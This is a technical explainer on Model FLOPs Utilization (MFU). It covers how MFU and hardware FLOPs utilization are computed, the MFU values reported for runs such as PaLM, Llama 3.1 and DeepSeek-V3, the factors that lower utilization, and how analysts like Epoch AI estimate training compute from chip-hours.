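# Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU) and estimating the training compute of AI models

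## How to compute MFU for a training run

Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU) is the share of a computer system's peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses for the calculations the model itself requires. At 40% MFU, a run does these calculations at 40% of the chipmaker's stated peak speed. Google researchers introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM to compare how efficiently different groups trained large models on different hardware. Engineers use it to see how much faster a run could be and to predict how long it will take. Outside analysts use an assumed MFU to estimate a model's training compute from the developer's chip count and training time.

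Computing MFU takes a single division, but people use different inputs, so the same run can come out at 41% or 20%.

### Counts, speeds and peak rates

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent fractions. Computation is counted in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Much of the literature doesn't clearly distinguish the two. NVIDIA, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) train many of the largest models, writes "TFLOPS" on its data sheets for trillions of operations per second, and the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* warns that many sources use "FLOPs" for a speed.

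A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are in large matrices. Training processes each batch of text in two phases. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token through a series of multiplications with those matrices. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how to change each parameter to improve the predictions.

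The peak rate is the highest FLOP/s that a chip's maker states for a given number format, such as BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) derive it from the design of NVIDIA's H100. The chip has 132 processors, each capable of 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle, and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 989 trillion FLOP/s. The processors' general top clock speed is 1.98 billion cycles per second, but the units that multiply BF16 matrices reach only 1.83 billion, so using the faster clock gives a peak about 8% too high.

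### Six FLOP per parameter per token

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. A token enters a layer as a list of numbers. For each parameter in the layer's matrix, the chip multiplies the parameter by one of those numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it requires two calculations for each matrix. One finds how the model's error depends on the matrix's parameters, which training uses to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, which the chips need to repeat the process for the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the same textbook, shows in a full derivation that each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward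 one. So the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6.

Over a whole run, this gives the well-known rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* states it in this form and credits scaling-law papers from OpenAI and DeepMind.

Two adjustments make the rule more exact. The first is to subtract the parameters of the input embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. The second applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, the right number is the active parameters, those used for each token. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of training and serving systems, makes both adjustments in its MFU formula.

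### The attention term

The six-FLOP rule covers multiplications by parameters, but transformers also do arithmetic that involves no parameters. In attention, the model compares each token with the other tokens in the sequence and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Each layer does this in several parallel "heads", which work on short lists of numbers whose length is the head size.

To compare one token with every token in the sequence, a head spends 2 × head size × sequence length FLOP. Mixing the results costs the same again. That makes 4 in the forward pass, and tripling it for the backward pass gives 12:

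attention FLOP per token = 12 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length

Unlike the parameter term, the attention term grows with the length of the text. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, attention in a typical transformer takes as many FLOPs as all the parameter multiplications in the layers once the sequence length is eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token between layers). For a width of 8,192, that is about 64,000 tokens. In shorter sequences, the parameter multiplications take more FLOPs, but attention can still be a good part of the total.

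A language model predicts each token from earlier ones only, so half of the comparisons in attention are unnecessary, but the formula with the factor 12 counts them anyway. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, the documentation of an open-source training library, explains that the library also used to count all of them and now counts half. Its developers warn that MFU figures from different codebases are comparable only if the codebases count attention the same way.

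### Dividing by the peak

Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*, a note on the company's own AI chips, defines MFU as observed throughput divided by the throughput that the system would reach at 100% of peak. For a language model, throughput means tokens per second. Written out:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

Only the tokens per second must be measured; the other inputs come from the model's design and the chip's specifications. MaxText points out that MFU is also the shortest time in which the chips could theoretically process a batch, divided by the time they actually took.

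For example, in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained a model from the Llama 3 family with 8.03 billion parameters, including 525 million in the input embedding. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, a head size of 128, and a sequence length of 8,192 tokens.

- Parameter term: 6 × (8.03 billion − 0.525 billion) = 45.0 billion FLOP per token.
- Attention term: 12 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 8,192 = 12.9 billion FLOP per token.
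- Total: 57.9 billion FLOP per token.

Now assume that each chip is an H100 and processes 7,000 tokens per second. The model's calculations then need 7,000 × 57.9 billion, or about 405 trillion FLOP/s. Against a peak of 989 trillion, MFU is 41%. Google's wording leads to the same place: at full peak speed the chip would process about 17,100 tokens per second, and 7,000 is 41% of that. (Hu's own BF16 run, on NVIDIA's newer GB200, processed 18,812 tokens per second per chip against a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, which makes 43.6%.)

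MFU lets us estimate how long a training run will take. Training on one trillion tokens at 57.9 billion FLOP per token takes 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. On 1,024 of these chips at 41% MFU, the run would last about 39 hours.

The 41% depends on the choices behind it. Nothing about the run changes in this table, only the way of counting:

| FLOP counted per token | Total | Peak rate used | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
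| Non-embedding parameters and full attention, as Hu counts | 57.9 billion | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 41% |
| The same with half the attention, as MaxText counts | 51.5 billion | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 36% |
| 6 × all parameters, no attention | 48.2 billion | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 34% |
| 6 × non-embedding parameters, no attention | 45.0 billion | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 32% |
| As Hu counts, with the "sparse" peak | 57.9 billion | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 20% |

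The short formula, 6 × all parameters, gives 34% because its two simplifications partly cancel. It omits 12.9 billion FLOP of attention and adds about 3.2 billion for an embedding table that requires almost no arithmetic.

The importance of the attention term depends on the run. In Hu's model, it makes up 22% of the total. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits it with little loss of accuracy. Attention was only about 2% of the FLOP in that model's main training phase, because tokens attended only to tokens in the same document. For very long sequences, omitting the term would make the result badly wrong. At 131,072 tokens, the attention term of Hu's model would be more than four times the parameter term.

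### Dense and sparse peaks

The last row of the table comes from an easy mistake in reading NVIDIA's data sheets. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16 on the H100, twice the rate that Pedersen and colleagues derive, and marks the number with an asterisk. A footnote in another version of the sheet (NVIDIA, 2024) explains that the figures are for sparse calculations and are half as high without sparsity.

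Sparsity here means that some of the numbers in a matrix are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. According to NVIDIA, this doubles the speed of the chip's matrix units. Ordinary training multiplies dense matrices, which lack this pattern, so it can't reach the sparse rate. The dense peak is therefore the right divisor for MFU, and using the sparse peak instead halves the result.

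Sometimes you have to calculate the dense rate from another published figure. For the GB200, Hu started from NVIDIA's figure for a cabinet of 72 chips, 360,000 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity. Hu divided this by 72, then by two to remove the effect of sparsity, to get the 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

### Hardware FLOPs Utilization

Chips often do more arithmetic than the model requires, mainly to save memory. The backward pass needs the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take a lot of memory to store. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the example of a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 that trains on 4 million tokens at a time. Storing all its activations would take about 84 terabytes. Many training runs therefore discard most activations and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. This is called activation recomputation,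 rematerialization or activation checkpointing.

Hardware FLOPs Utilization (HFU) is calculated like MFU, but it counts every FLOP the chips execute, including repeated work. If a run recomputes the whole forward pass, HFU is 4/3 of MFU. The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the model requires the compute of three forward passes, while the chips execute four. The 41% MFU in the example therefore corresponds to an HFU of about 55%. Google converted in the other direction when it compared its chips with published results for Megatron, NVIDIA's training software. Those results included recomputation, so Google multiplied them by 0.75.

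The factor holds only for full recomputation. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper et al., 2022) presents a selective method that recomputes only the part of attention that takes a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), this adds 2.7% to the FLOP, so HFU and MFU are almost equal. Converting a published HFU to MFU therefore requires knowing how much the run recomputed.

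Recomputation that adds a third more arithmetic can take more than a third longer. On a single layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, Korthikanti and colleagues measured 19.6 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes without recomputation and 27.2 with it, an increase of 39%. Their software ran some communication between chips at the same time as the arithmetic of the backward pass. The backward pass therefore took 11.9 milliseconds, well under twice the 7.7 of the forward pass, so repeating the forward pass added proportionally more time than the FLOP count suggests.

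Google left recomputation out of MFU so that the measure would translate directly into training speed. Recomputation raises HFU but doesn't move the model further through its training data. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 chips, and replacing full recomputation with their new methods raised MFU from 42.1% to 54.2% and made training 29% faster. By the factors above, HFU would have gone from about 56% to about 55%, so it would not have shown the improvement.

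### The "GPU utilization" on monitoring screens

The tools that come with GPUs report "GPU utilization", the percentage of time the chip is running any program. This differs from both MFU and HFU, because a chip that spends most of a second waiting for data from memory can still count as busy for the whole second.

In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) recorded MFU and GPU utilization in almost 3,000 short training runs on six kinds of GPU. When a chip processed one sequence at a time, MFU was about 1%, while GPU utilization on the NVIDIA chips was already 40–55%. With 128 sequences at a time, MFU reached 28–44% and GPU utilization was near 90%. On an AMD chip, the monitoring tool displayed 100% throughout, because its counter registers only whether the chip is active. A reported GPU utilization of 95% therefore can't be used to estimate MFU.

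Other counters on the chip give a much closer estimate of MFU. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA multiply the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. For plain matrix multiplications, the result came within 1 to 3 percentage points of MFU. The measure is conceptually closer to HFU, because it counts all the work the matrix units do, including recomputation and operations on the zeros that software adds to make matrices fit the hardware.

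Using hardware counters avoids the need to count the model's FLOP by hand, which can introduce errors. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in NVIDIA's fleet, but the counters showed 26% utilization. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to the training software, whose formula treated the expert blocks as four times as wide as they were and so overstated the model's FLOP about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18%.

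## What MFU values training runs reach, and why

The corrected figure of 18% is low but not unusual. Published MFU values for large training runs range from about 8% to 56%. Dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters, often reach around 40%, while large mixture-of-experts models mostly stay between 20% and 35%. Many of the newest figures are lower than those from 2022, although today's chips are much faster.

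### Reported values

In 2022, Google compared PaLM's MFU of 46% with 21% for GPT-3, 30% for Megatron-Turing NLG and 32% for Gopher. Google warned that PaLM's MFU is not directly comparable with the others because its layers run attention and the feedforward block in parallel instead of one after the other, which gave it an advantage. Google's benchmarks on TPU v4 chips, the type PaLM used, reached 44–56%, but they used synthetic text and stopped before the models were fully trained.

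*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) cites an MFU of 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model from 2024 trained on H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data for safety, reached 56% on the same chip.

Mixture-of-experts models reach lower MFU. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes a production training system that reached 28–32% with a 352-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives speeds in FLOP/s for the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which work out to 30–34% of the BF16 peak. NVIDIA's figures come from tuned benchmarks in which the software forces every expert to take an equal share of the tokens.

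Beam, a model from the company Reflection, is a better guide to a complete run. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% in steady state and 18% including the warm-up after restarts.

Ordinary research jobs can have an MFU just as low. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 20% for further training of small Qwen3 models on Turkish legal text. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 jobs at NVIDIA and found an average of 25%, below the 35–50% they consider healthy.

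| Model or runs | Year | Chip | MFU | Counting convention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 21% | No recomputation | Google |
| Gopher | 2021 | TPU v3 | 32% | No recomputation | Google |
| Megatron benchmarks | 2021 | A100 | 32–39% | Converted from HFU | Google |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | A100 | 30% | No recomputation | Google |
| PaLM | 2022 | TPU v4 | 46% | No recomputation; parallel layers | Google |
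| TPU v4 benchmarks | 2022 | TPU v4 | 44–56% | No recomputation; synthetic data | Google |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | H100 | 38–43% | BF16 peak | Wani and colleagues |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 2025 | H100 | 56% | BF16 peak | *Deep Ignorance* |
| 352B mixture-of-experts | 2025 | H800 | 28–32% | BF16 peak | *MegaScale-MoE* |
| 608 research jobs | 2025 | H100 | 25% on average | BF16 peak; some jobs overcounted FLOP | Pedersen and colleagues |
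| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, further training | 2026 | H100 | 19–21% | BF16 peak; medians | *Mecellem Models* |
| Qwen3-235B benchmark | 2026 | H100 | 32% | BF16 run and peak; balanced experts | Calculated from NVIDIA |
| Qwen3-235B benchmark | 2026 | GB200 | 30% | BF16 run and peak; balanced experts | Calculated from NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 2026 | GB200 | 34% | BF16 run and peak; balanced experts | Calculated from NVIDIA |
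| Llama 3 8B, BF16 run | 2026 | GB200 | 44% | BF16 peak; full attention | Hu |
| Beam, pretraining | 2026 | GB300 | 21% steady, 18% with warm-up | BF16 peak; no attention | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam, 32K context | 2026 | GB300 | 13.7% | Same; median | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam, 512K context | 2026 | GB300 | 7.7% | Same; median | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The last two rows come from midtraining, a later phase in which Beam learned to handle long texts. Part of the drop in MFU probably comes from how Reflection counts FLOPs, because it leaves out attention, which accounts for more of the computation in long sequences. NVIDIA includes attention. When it lengthened Qwen3-235B's sequences from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens on the GB300, tokens per second fell by three quarters, but the counted speed rose from 974 to 1,150 trillion FLOP/s. By Reflection's method, MFU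 would have fallen by three quarters.

### What lowers MFU

Even a chip that does nothing but multiply large matrices stays below its peak rate. The peak assumes the top clock speed, but a chip slows its clock to limit power use and heat. In a test of large BF16 multiplications on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second against a maximum of 1.83 billion, which limits utilization to 74%. *Deep Ignorance* cites an engineering handbook that gives the H100's practical maximum as 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of the peak. The study's 56% utilization is 70% of that practical maximum.

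Memory bandwidth lowers MFU because the matrix units often have to wait for data. According to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on running trained models, an H100 must do about 590 FLOP for every byte it moves to or from memory before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. That figure assumes the FP8 peak; at the BF16 peak, it is about 295. Large matrix multiplications pass this threshold easily because they use each number many times. Other steps, such as normalization, do only a few operations on each number, so they take time but add almost nothing to the FLOP count.

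Mixture-of-experts models lose more time this way because their experts are small matrices. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time in the dense Llama 3 405B but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. Sorting the tokens by expert adds about 9% to a layer's running time. The GPU also sits idle when the CPU can't issue the many small operations fast enough.

**Communication between chips.** A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so it is split across several, which exchange data during every step. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer also sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts and collects the results. NVIDIA spread DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts over 64 chips. On H100s, which come eight to a server, this exchange would take nearly half of each step with standard software.

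Developers try to hide the delay from communication by running arithmetic at the same time, but the two compete for the chip's processors. Reflection found that its normalization code left too few processors for communication, and replacing that code shortened each training step by 10%. Using more chips for the same job also makes the delay harder to hide, because each chip has less arithmetic to do during communication. *MegaScale-MoE* reports that MFU fell from 32.5% to 27.9% as the number of GPUs increased.

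**Idle time in pipelines.** Developers often divide a model's layers among groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line. The batch passes through in smaller pieces, and the last group has nothing to do until the first piece arrives. With 8 groups and 32 pieces, a simple forward pass takes 39 time slots. Each group works in 32 of them and is idle for the other 7, or 18% of the time. Shorter pipelines have less idle time, and chips with more memory make them possible. For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA needed 8 groups with H100s but only 4 with GB200s.

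**Uneven expert loads.** The model routes each token to particular experts, and some experts get more tokens than others. Chips whose experts get fewer tokens have to wait for the busiest chip. If that chip has 30% more tokens than average, a chip with an average load is idle for 23% of the time spent on expert computation. NVIDIA's benchmarks avoid this loss by forcing equal loads, so real runs of the same models would probably have a lower MFU.

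Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days and recovered from 103 interruptions. Training typically resumed within ten minutes but took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its usual MFU. This slow recovery accounts for the difference between 21% and 18% MFU.

Neither figure includes time when training was stopped. Reflection accounts for that separately with goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that remained part of the final run. Goodput was 77%, partly because the cluster spent 1.7 days on other work. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of peak over the whole period. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also combines MFU and goodput, calculating the hardware capacity a run uses as model FLOP ÷ (MFU × goodput).

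Simple mistakes can lower utilization more than any of these. Pedersen and colleagues report that in one robotics job on 256 H100s, removing a debugging option that someone had left on raised utilization 2.5-fold.

### Why faster chips can have lower MFU

MFU falls when a chip's peak rate grows faster than the rate at which data can reach it. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) lists the specifications of recent NVIDIA chips. From the H100 to the B200, the FP8 peak and the memory bandwidth both more than doubled, but the connection to other servers stayed at 50 gigabytes per second. In the time needed to send one byte over that connection, an H100 can do about 40,000 FLOP and a B200 about 90,000. A job that depends on this connection therefore uses a smaller share of the newer chip's peak.

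NVIDIA links 72 GB200s through a much faster internal network, so all 64 chips that share DeepSeek-V3's experts fit inside it. The main bottleneck then becomes the processor that issues work to them.

Training still gets faster on GPUs with a higher peak throughput, even when MFU falls. In NVIDIA's BF16 benchmarks of Qwen3-235B, an H100 processed 2,132 tokens per second at 32% MFU, and a GB200 processed 5,100 at 30%. *MegaScale-MoE* compares several kinds of GPU on a smaller model and also reports lower MFU on chips with a higher peak.

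### Runs in FP8 and FP4

A run that uses a shorter number format has at least two possible peaks. On recent NVIDIA chips, the peak doubles from BF16 to FP8 and again from FP8 to FP4. The choice of peak can change MFU by a factor of two or four:

| Run | Tokens per second per chip | MFU against BF16 peak | MFU against the shorter format's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, GB200, BF16 | 5,100 | 30% | – |
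| Qwen3-235B, GB200, FP8 | 6,212 | 37% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, GB200, BF16 | 18,812 | 44% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, GB200, fastest FP4 | 37,877 | 88% | 22% |

The first two rows use NVIDIA's speeds and the last two use Hu's. FP8 made Qwen3-235B training 22% faster, but its MFU rises to 37% if calculated with the BF16 peak and falls to 18% with the FP8 peak, which is twice as high.

Hu calls the figure based on the BF16 peak "BF16 MFU". It measures effective training speed, not how busy the FP4 units are, and it can exceed 100%. That makes it useful for comparing the speed of two runs on the same chip. (Hu's FP4 run also processed more sequences at a time and did less recomputation, so the format alone doesn't explain the doubling in speed.)

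The shorter format's peak is a poor fit too, because these runs still do part of their arithmetic in BF16. Pedersen and colleagues use a weighted peak instead:

effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum of (FLOP in each format ÷ peak rate for that format)

If half the FLOP are done in a format with a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and half in one with a peak of 5,000 trillion, the effective peak is 3,333 trillion. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes training software for consumer GPUs, adds up the shortest possible times for the work in each format and divides the total by the actual time. This gives the same MFU as using the effective peak.

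Under either method, MFU usually drops when a run switches to a number format with fewer bits, because the actual speedup is smaller than the increase in peak throughput. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports only 4–19% more throughput from FP8 than from BF16. In a run on 6,144 GB200s, Pedersen and colleagues saw MFU rise when engineers switched from a mix of formats to BF16 alone, while the speed stayed about the same.

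### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it gets. Usually, some chips generate the attempts while others do the training, and a published MFU may cover only the training chips.

In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, four for training and four for generation. In the standard schedule, the training chips spent 49.5% of each step waiting for attempts and rewards. ThunderSync starts processing each attempt as soon as its reward arrives. This raised the training chips' MFU from 24.0% to 45.9% and made each step 1.91 times faster, without speeding up the arithmetic.

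The 45.9% MFU is the training FLOP divided by the product of the step's full duration and the combined peak rate of the four training chips. It includes the time spent waiting for the generating chips but leaves out those chips' FLOP and peak rate. Using the combined peak rate of all eight chips instead would give about 23%.

The FLOP from generation would probably add only a little to that. A model generates text one token at a time, which takes little arithmetic for each byte read from memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* puts this ratio below 74 FLOP per byte at realistic batch sizes, so an H100 would reach at most about an eighth of its FP8 peak.

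In larger systems, the training chips can be a small minority. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips, with 3.9 to 5.4 used for generation for every one used for training, so a training MFU would cover only about a fifth or a sixth of them.

### Choosing a value for an unreported run

The best starting point for estimating MFU is a published run with the same chip, number format, architecture and training stage. Wani and colleagues choose by chip generation, using Llama 3.1's 38–43% for the H100 and related chips and assuming 25–35% for older chips such as the A100. These ranges are reasonable for dense models, though the A100 runs in Google's comparison reached 30–39%. For a large mixture-of-experts model, 38–43% would probably be too high even on H100s, because the published figures for such models are closer to 30%.

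For a large mixture-of-experts model pretrained in BF16 on GB200s or GB300s, an MFU range of 18–35% covers both Beam's 18%, which comes from a real run with many restarts, and NVIDIA's 34%, which comes from a tuned benchmark with perfectly balanced experts. If the chip-hours include time when training had stopped, the lower end should be about 14%.

For an FP8 run, the MFU must be multiplied by the same peak it was calculated from. NVIDIA's FP8 benchmarks on the GB200 reach 37–42% of the BF16 peak, or 18–21% of the FP8 peak. Multiplying the FP8 peak by 40% would therefore double the compute estimate. Long-context training needs a lower MFU range if the published figure leaves out attention, and reinforcement learning needs separate figures for the chips that train the model and the chips that generate its outputs.

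Published values may also be higher than typical, since developers have more reason to publish a good MFU than a poor one. In NVIDIA's internal data, which has less of this bias, jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35% and jobs on 5,888 chips averaged 14%. The average research job probably has a lower MFU than a very large training run, which its developer has good reason to tune. Assuming a single percentage still hides a lot of uncertainty, because estimated training compute is proportional to MFU. A range of 18–35% alone makes the highest estimate almost twice the lowest.

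## How to estimate training compute from chip-hours

Utilization is the last of several inputs an outside analyst needs to estimate training compute. Epoch AI, a research organization with a public database of over 3,500 machine learning models, has published instructions for the whole calculation, first in a 2022 guide and now in the database's documentation. Epoch uses one method that starts from the model and its data and another that starts from the chips.

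### Operation counting and the hardware method

The 2022 guide, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, gives this formula for operation counting:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and the factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes. For a language model, the examples are tokens, and the formula becomes the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If a developer describes only the architecture, an analyst can add up the FLOP in each layer. For the original 2017 transformer, this gives about 310 million FLOP per token in the forward pass. Multiplying by 3 and by the 300,000 training batches of 25,000 tokens gives a total of about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

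The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak rate × utilization

The utilization here has to be MFU, because HFU could make the estimate a third too high.

Both methods estimate the compute used to train the final model, including the pretraining of any base model it builds on. They leave out earlier trial runs, which developers seldom report.

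### Five choices in order

1. **Chip-hours.** Some developers publish them. Otherwise the analyst multiplies chips by time, and the chips must be those the run used. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a cluster of 24,000 GPUs but used at most 16,000 of them, so counting the whole cluster would add 50%.
2. **Chip model.** When a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI guesses from the institution and the year: Google, for example, would have used its own TPUs. The version matters too. NVIDIA lists a peak for the PCIe card version of the H100 that is 24% below that of the SXM version common in large clusters.
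3. **Number format.** Models from before 2019 mostly used FP32, with 32 bits per number. For later models from large companies, the guide assumes FP16 or BF16, because a company that pays for a large run has reason to use the faster format.
4. **Peak rate.** This comes from the data sheet for that chip and format, without sparsity.
5. **Utilization.** The guide suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks.

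The evidence behind those defaults was mixed. OpenAI had assumed 33% in earlier estimates, and the guide cites 25% for GPT-3. It also cites 43–52% from NVIDIA's Megatron software, or 32–39% after Google's correction for recomputation. For other networks, Marius Hobbhahn ran 13 image classifiers on a single GPU and mostly found utilization of 30–75%. A single GPU doesn't have to wait for data from others, so these values are weak evidence about large clusters.

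The guide's worked example is Image GPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days of training but no number format, so Epoch AI assumed FP16, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 30% ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A utilization of 40% would raise this estimate by a third. Assuming the wrong number format could change it more. MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's matrix units. Epoch AI's current documentation, *Estimation*, says these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

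Epoch AI estimated the training compute of a few models with enough published detail, using both operation counting and chip-hours, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It still prefers operation counting because utilization is hard to estimate from outside, but it recommends using both methods as a check where possible. The agreement is reassuring, but it comes from models whose developers disclosed a lot. If a model has no published parameter or token count, the chip-hour estimate can't be checked against an operation count.

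### Current advice and confidence grades

The documentation still recommends counting operations when possible, but it no longer gives a single default utilization for language models. It lists 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs and recommends estimating unknown utilization from comparable models of the same period. It counts every FLOP equally, regardless of number format.

Each record in the database also has a confidence grade. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% confidence intervals:

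| Grade | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times, either way | Reported figures, or only the utilization assumed |
| Likely | Within 10 times | Further ambiguity, such as MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | Within about 31 times | Plausible ranges for training time and hardware, as for GPT-4 |

A grade describes the most uncertain of three values: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. The compute estimate for a model graded "Speculative" may therefore be more certain than the grade indicates.

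An estimate that is missing only the utilization counts as "Confident", on the grounds that utilization plausibly falls within 30–50%. That is a little optimistic. Beam averaged about 14% of peak over all of pretraining, so an analyst who assumed 40% would have overestimated its compute by a factor of almost three, which is about the largest error the grade allows. In a separate analysis of research spending at companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI itself assumed an MFU of only 15–35% for pretraining.

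### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta published enough about this model for both calculations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, and Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours.

- Operation counting: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Hardware method: 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 40% ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

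Meta's own total is also 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware estimate is 16% higher. It assumes 40% utilization, a round value from the middle of Meta's reported MFU range. The chip-hours and the counted FLOP imply a utilization of about 35%, lower than any figure Meta reported.

Downtime could explain much of this. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If the chip-hours include the remaining time, up to a tenth of them did no useful training, and the hardware estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

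The six-FLOP rule also leaves out attention. With 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the full attention term adds about 0.2 trillion FLOP per token to the 2.43 trillion for the parameters. That raises the counted total by 8%, to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for this model give nearly the same FLOP per token. Together, the two corrections put the counted figure slightly above the hardware figure.

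Later training stages complicate the comparison further. Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens while increasing the sequence length to 128K tokens. Its description suggests that this stage came after the 15.6 trillion tokens, in which case the parameter term alone adds 5% to the compute. At the full 128K length, attention would take more FLOP per token than the parameters. The model card doesn't specify whether the chip-hours it lists include this stage or the post-training that followed.

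A gap of 16% is small for this kind of estimate, but Llama 3.1 405B is a favorable case because its MFU was published. The same model card lists 7.0 million GPU-hours for the 70B model and 1.46 million for the 8B model. Each was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the six-FLOP rule implies utilization of 25% for the 70B model and 14% for the 8B. An analyst who applied the 405B model's 40% to them would overestimate their compute by factors of 1.6 and 2.9, respectively. The card doesn't explain the difference, and the hours may cover more than pretraining.

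Taking MFU from a benchmark can also mislead. NVIDIA reached about 55% MFU with the 405B model in BF16 on up to 2,304 H100s, in 50-step runs on synthetic data. At 55% MFU, the hardware estimate for Meta's run would be 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 60% above the count.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak

DeepSeek-V3's developer trained it largely in FP8, so here the choice of peak matters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. Another 124,000 hours went into extending the context and post-training. Operation counting gives:

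6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

(Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would make this 18 times too high.)

The H800 has the same BF16 peak as the H100, 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the reported hours, so the run's utilization was about 35% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak. Both figures are slightly low because the FLOP count omits attention and the extra work of training the model to predict more than one token ahead.

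An analyst can use either percentage, but only with its own peak:

| Utilization | Peak rate used | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 34.6% | BF16, 989 trillion FLOP/s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 17.3% | FP8, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 34.6% | FP8, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 17.3% | BF16, 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

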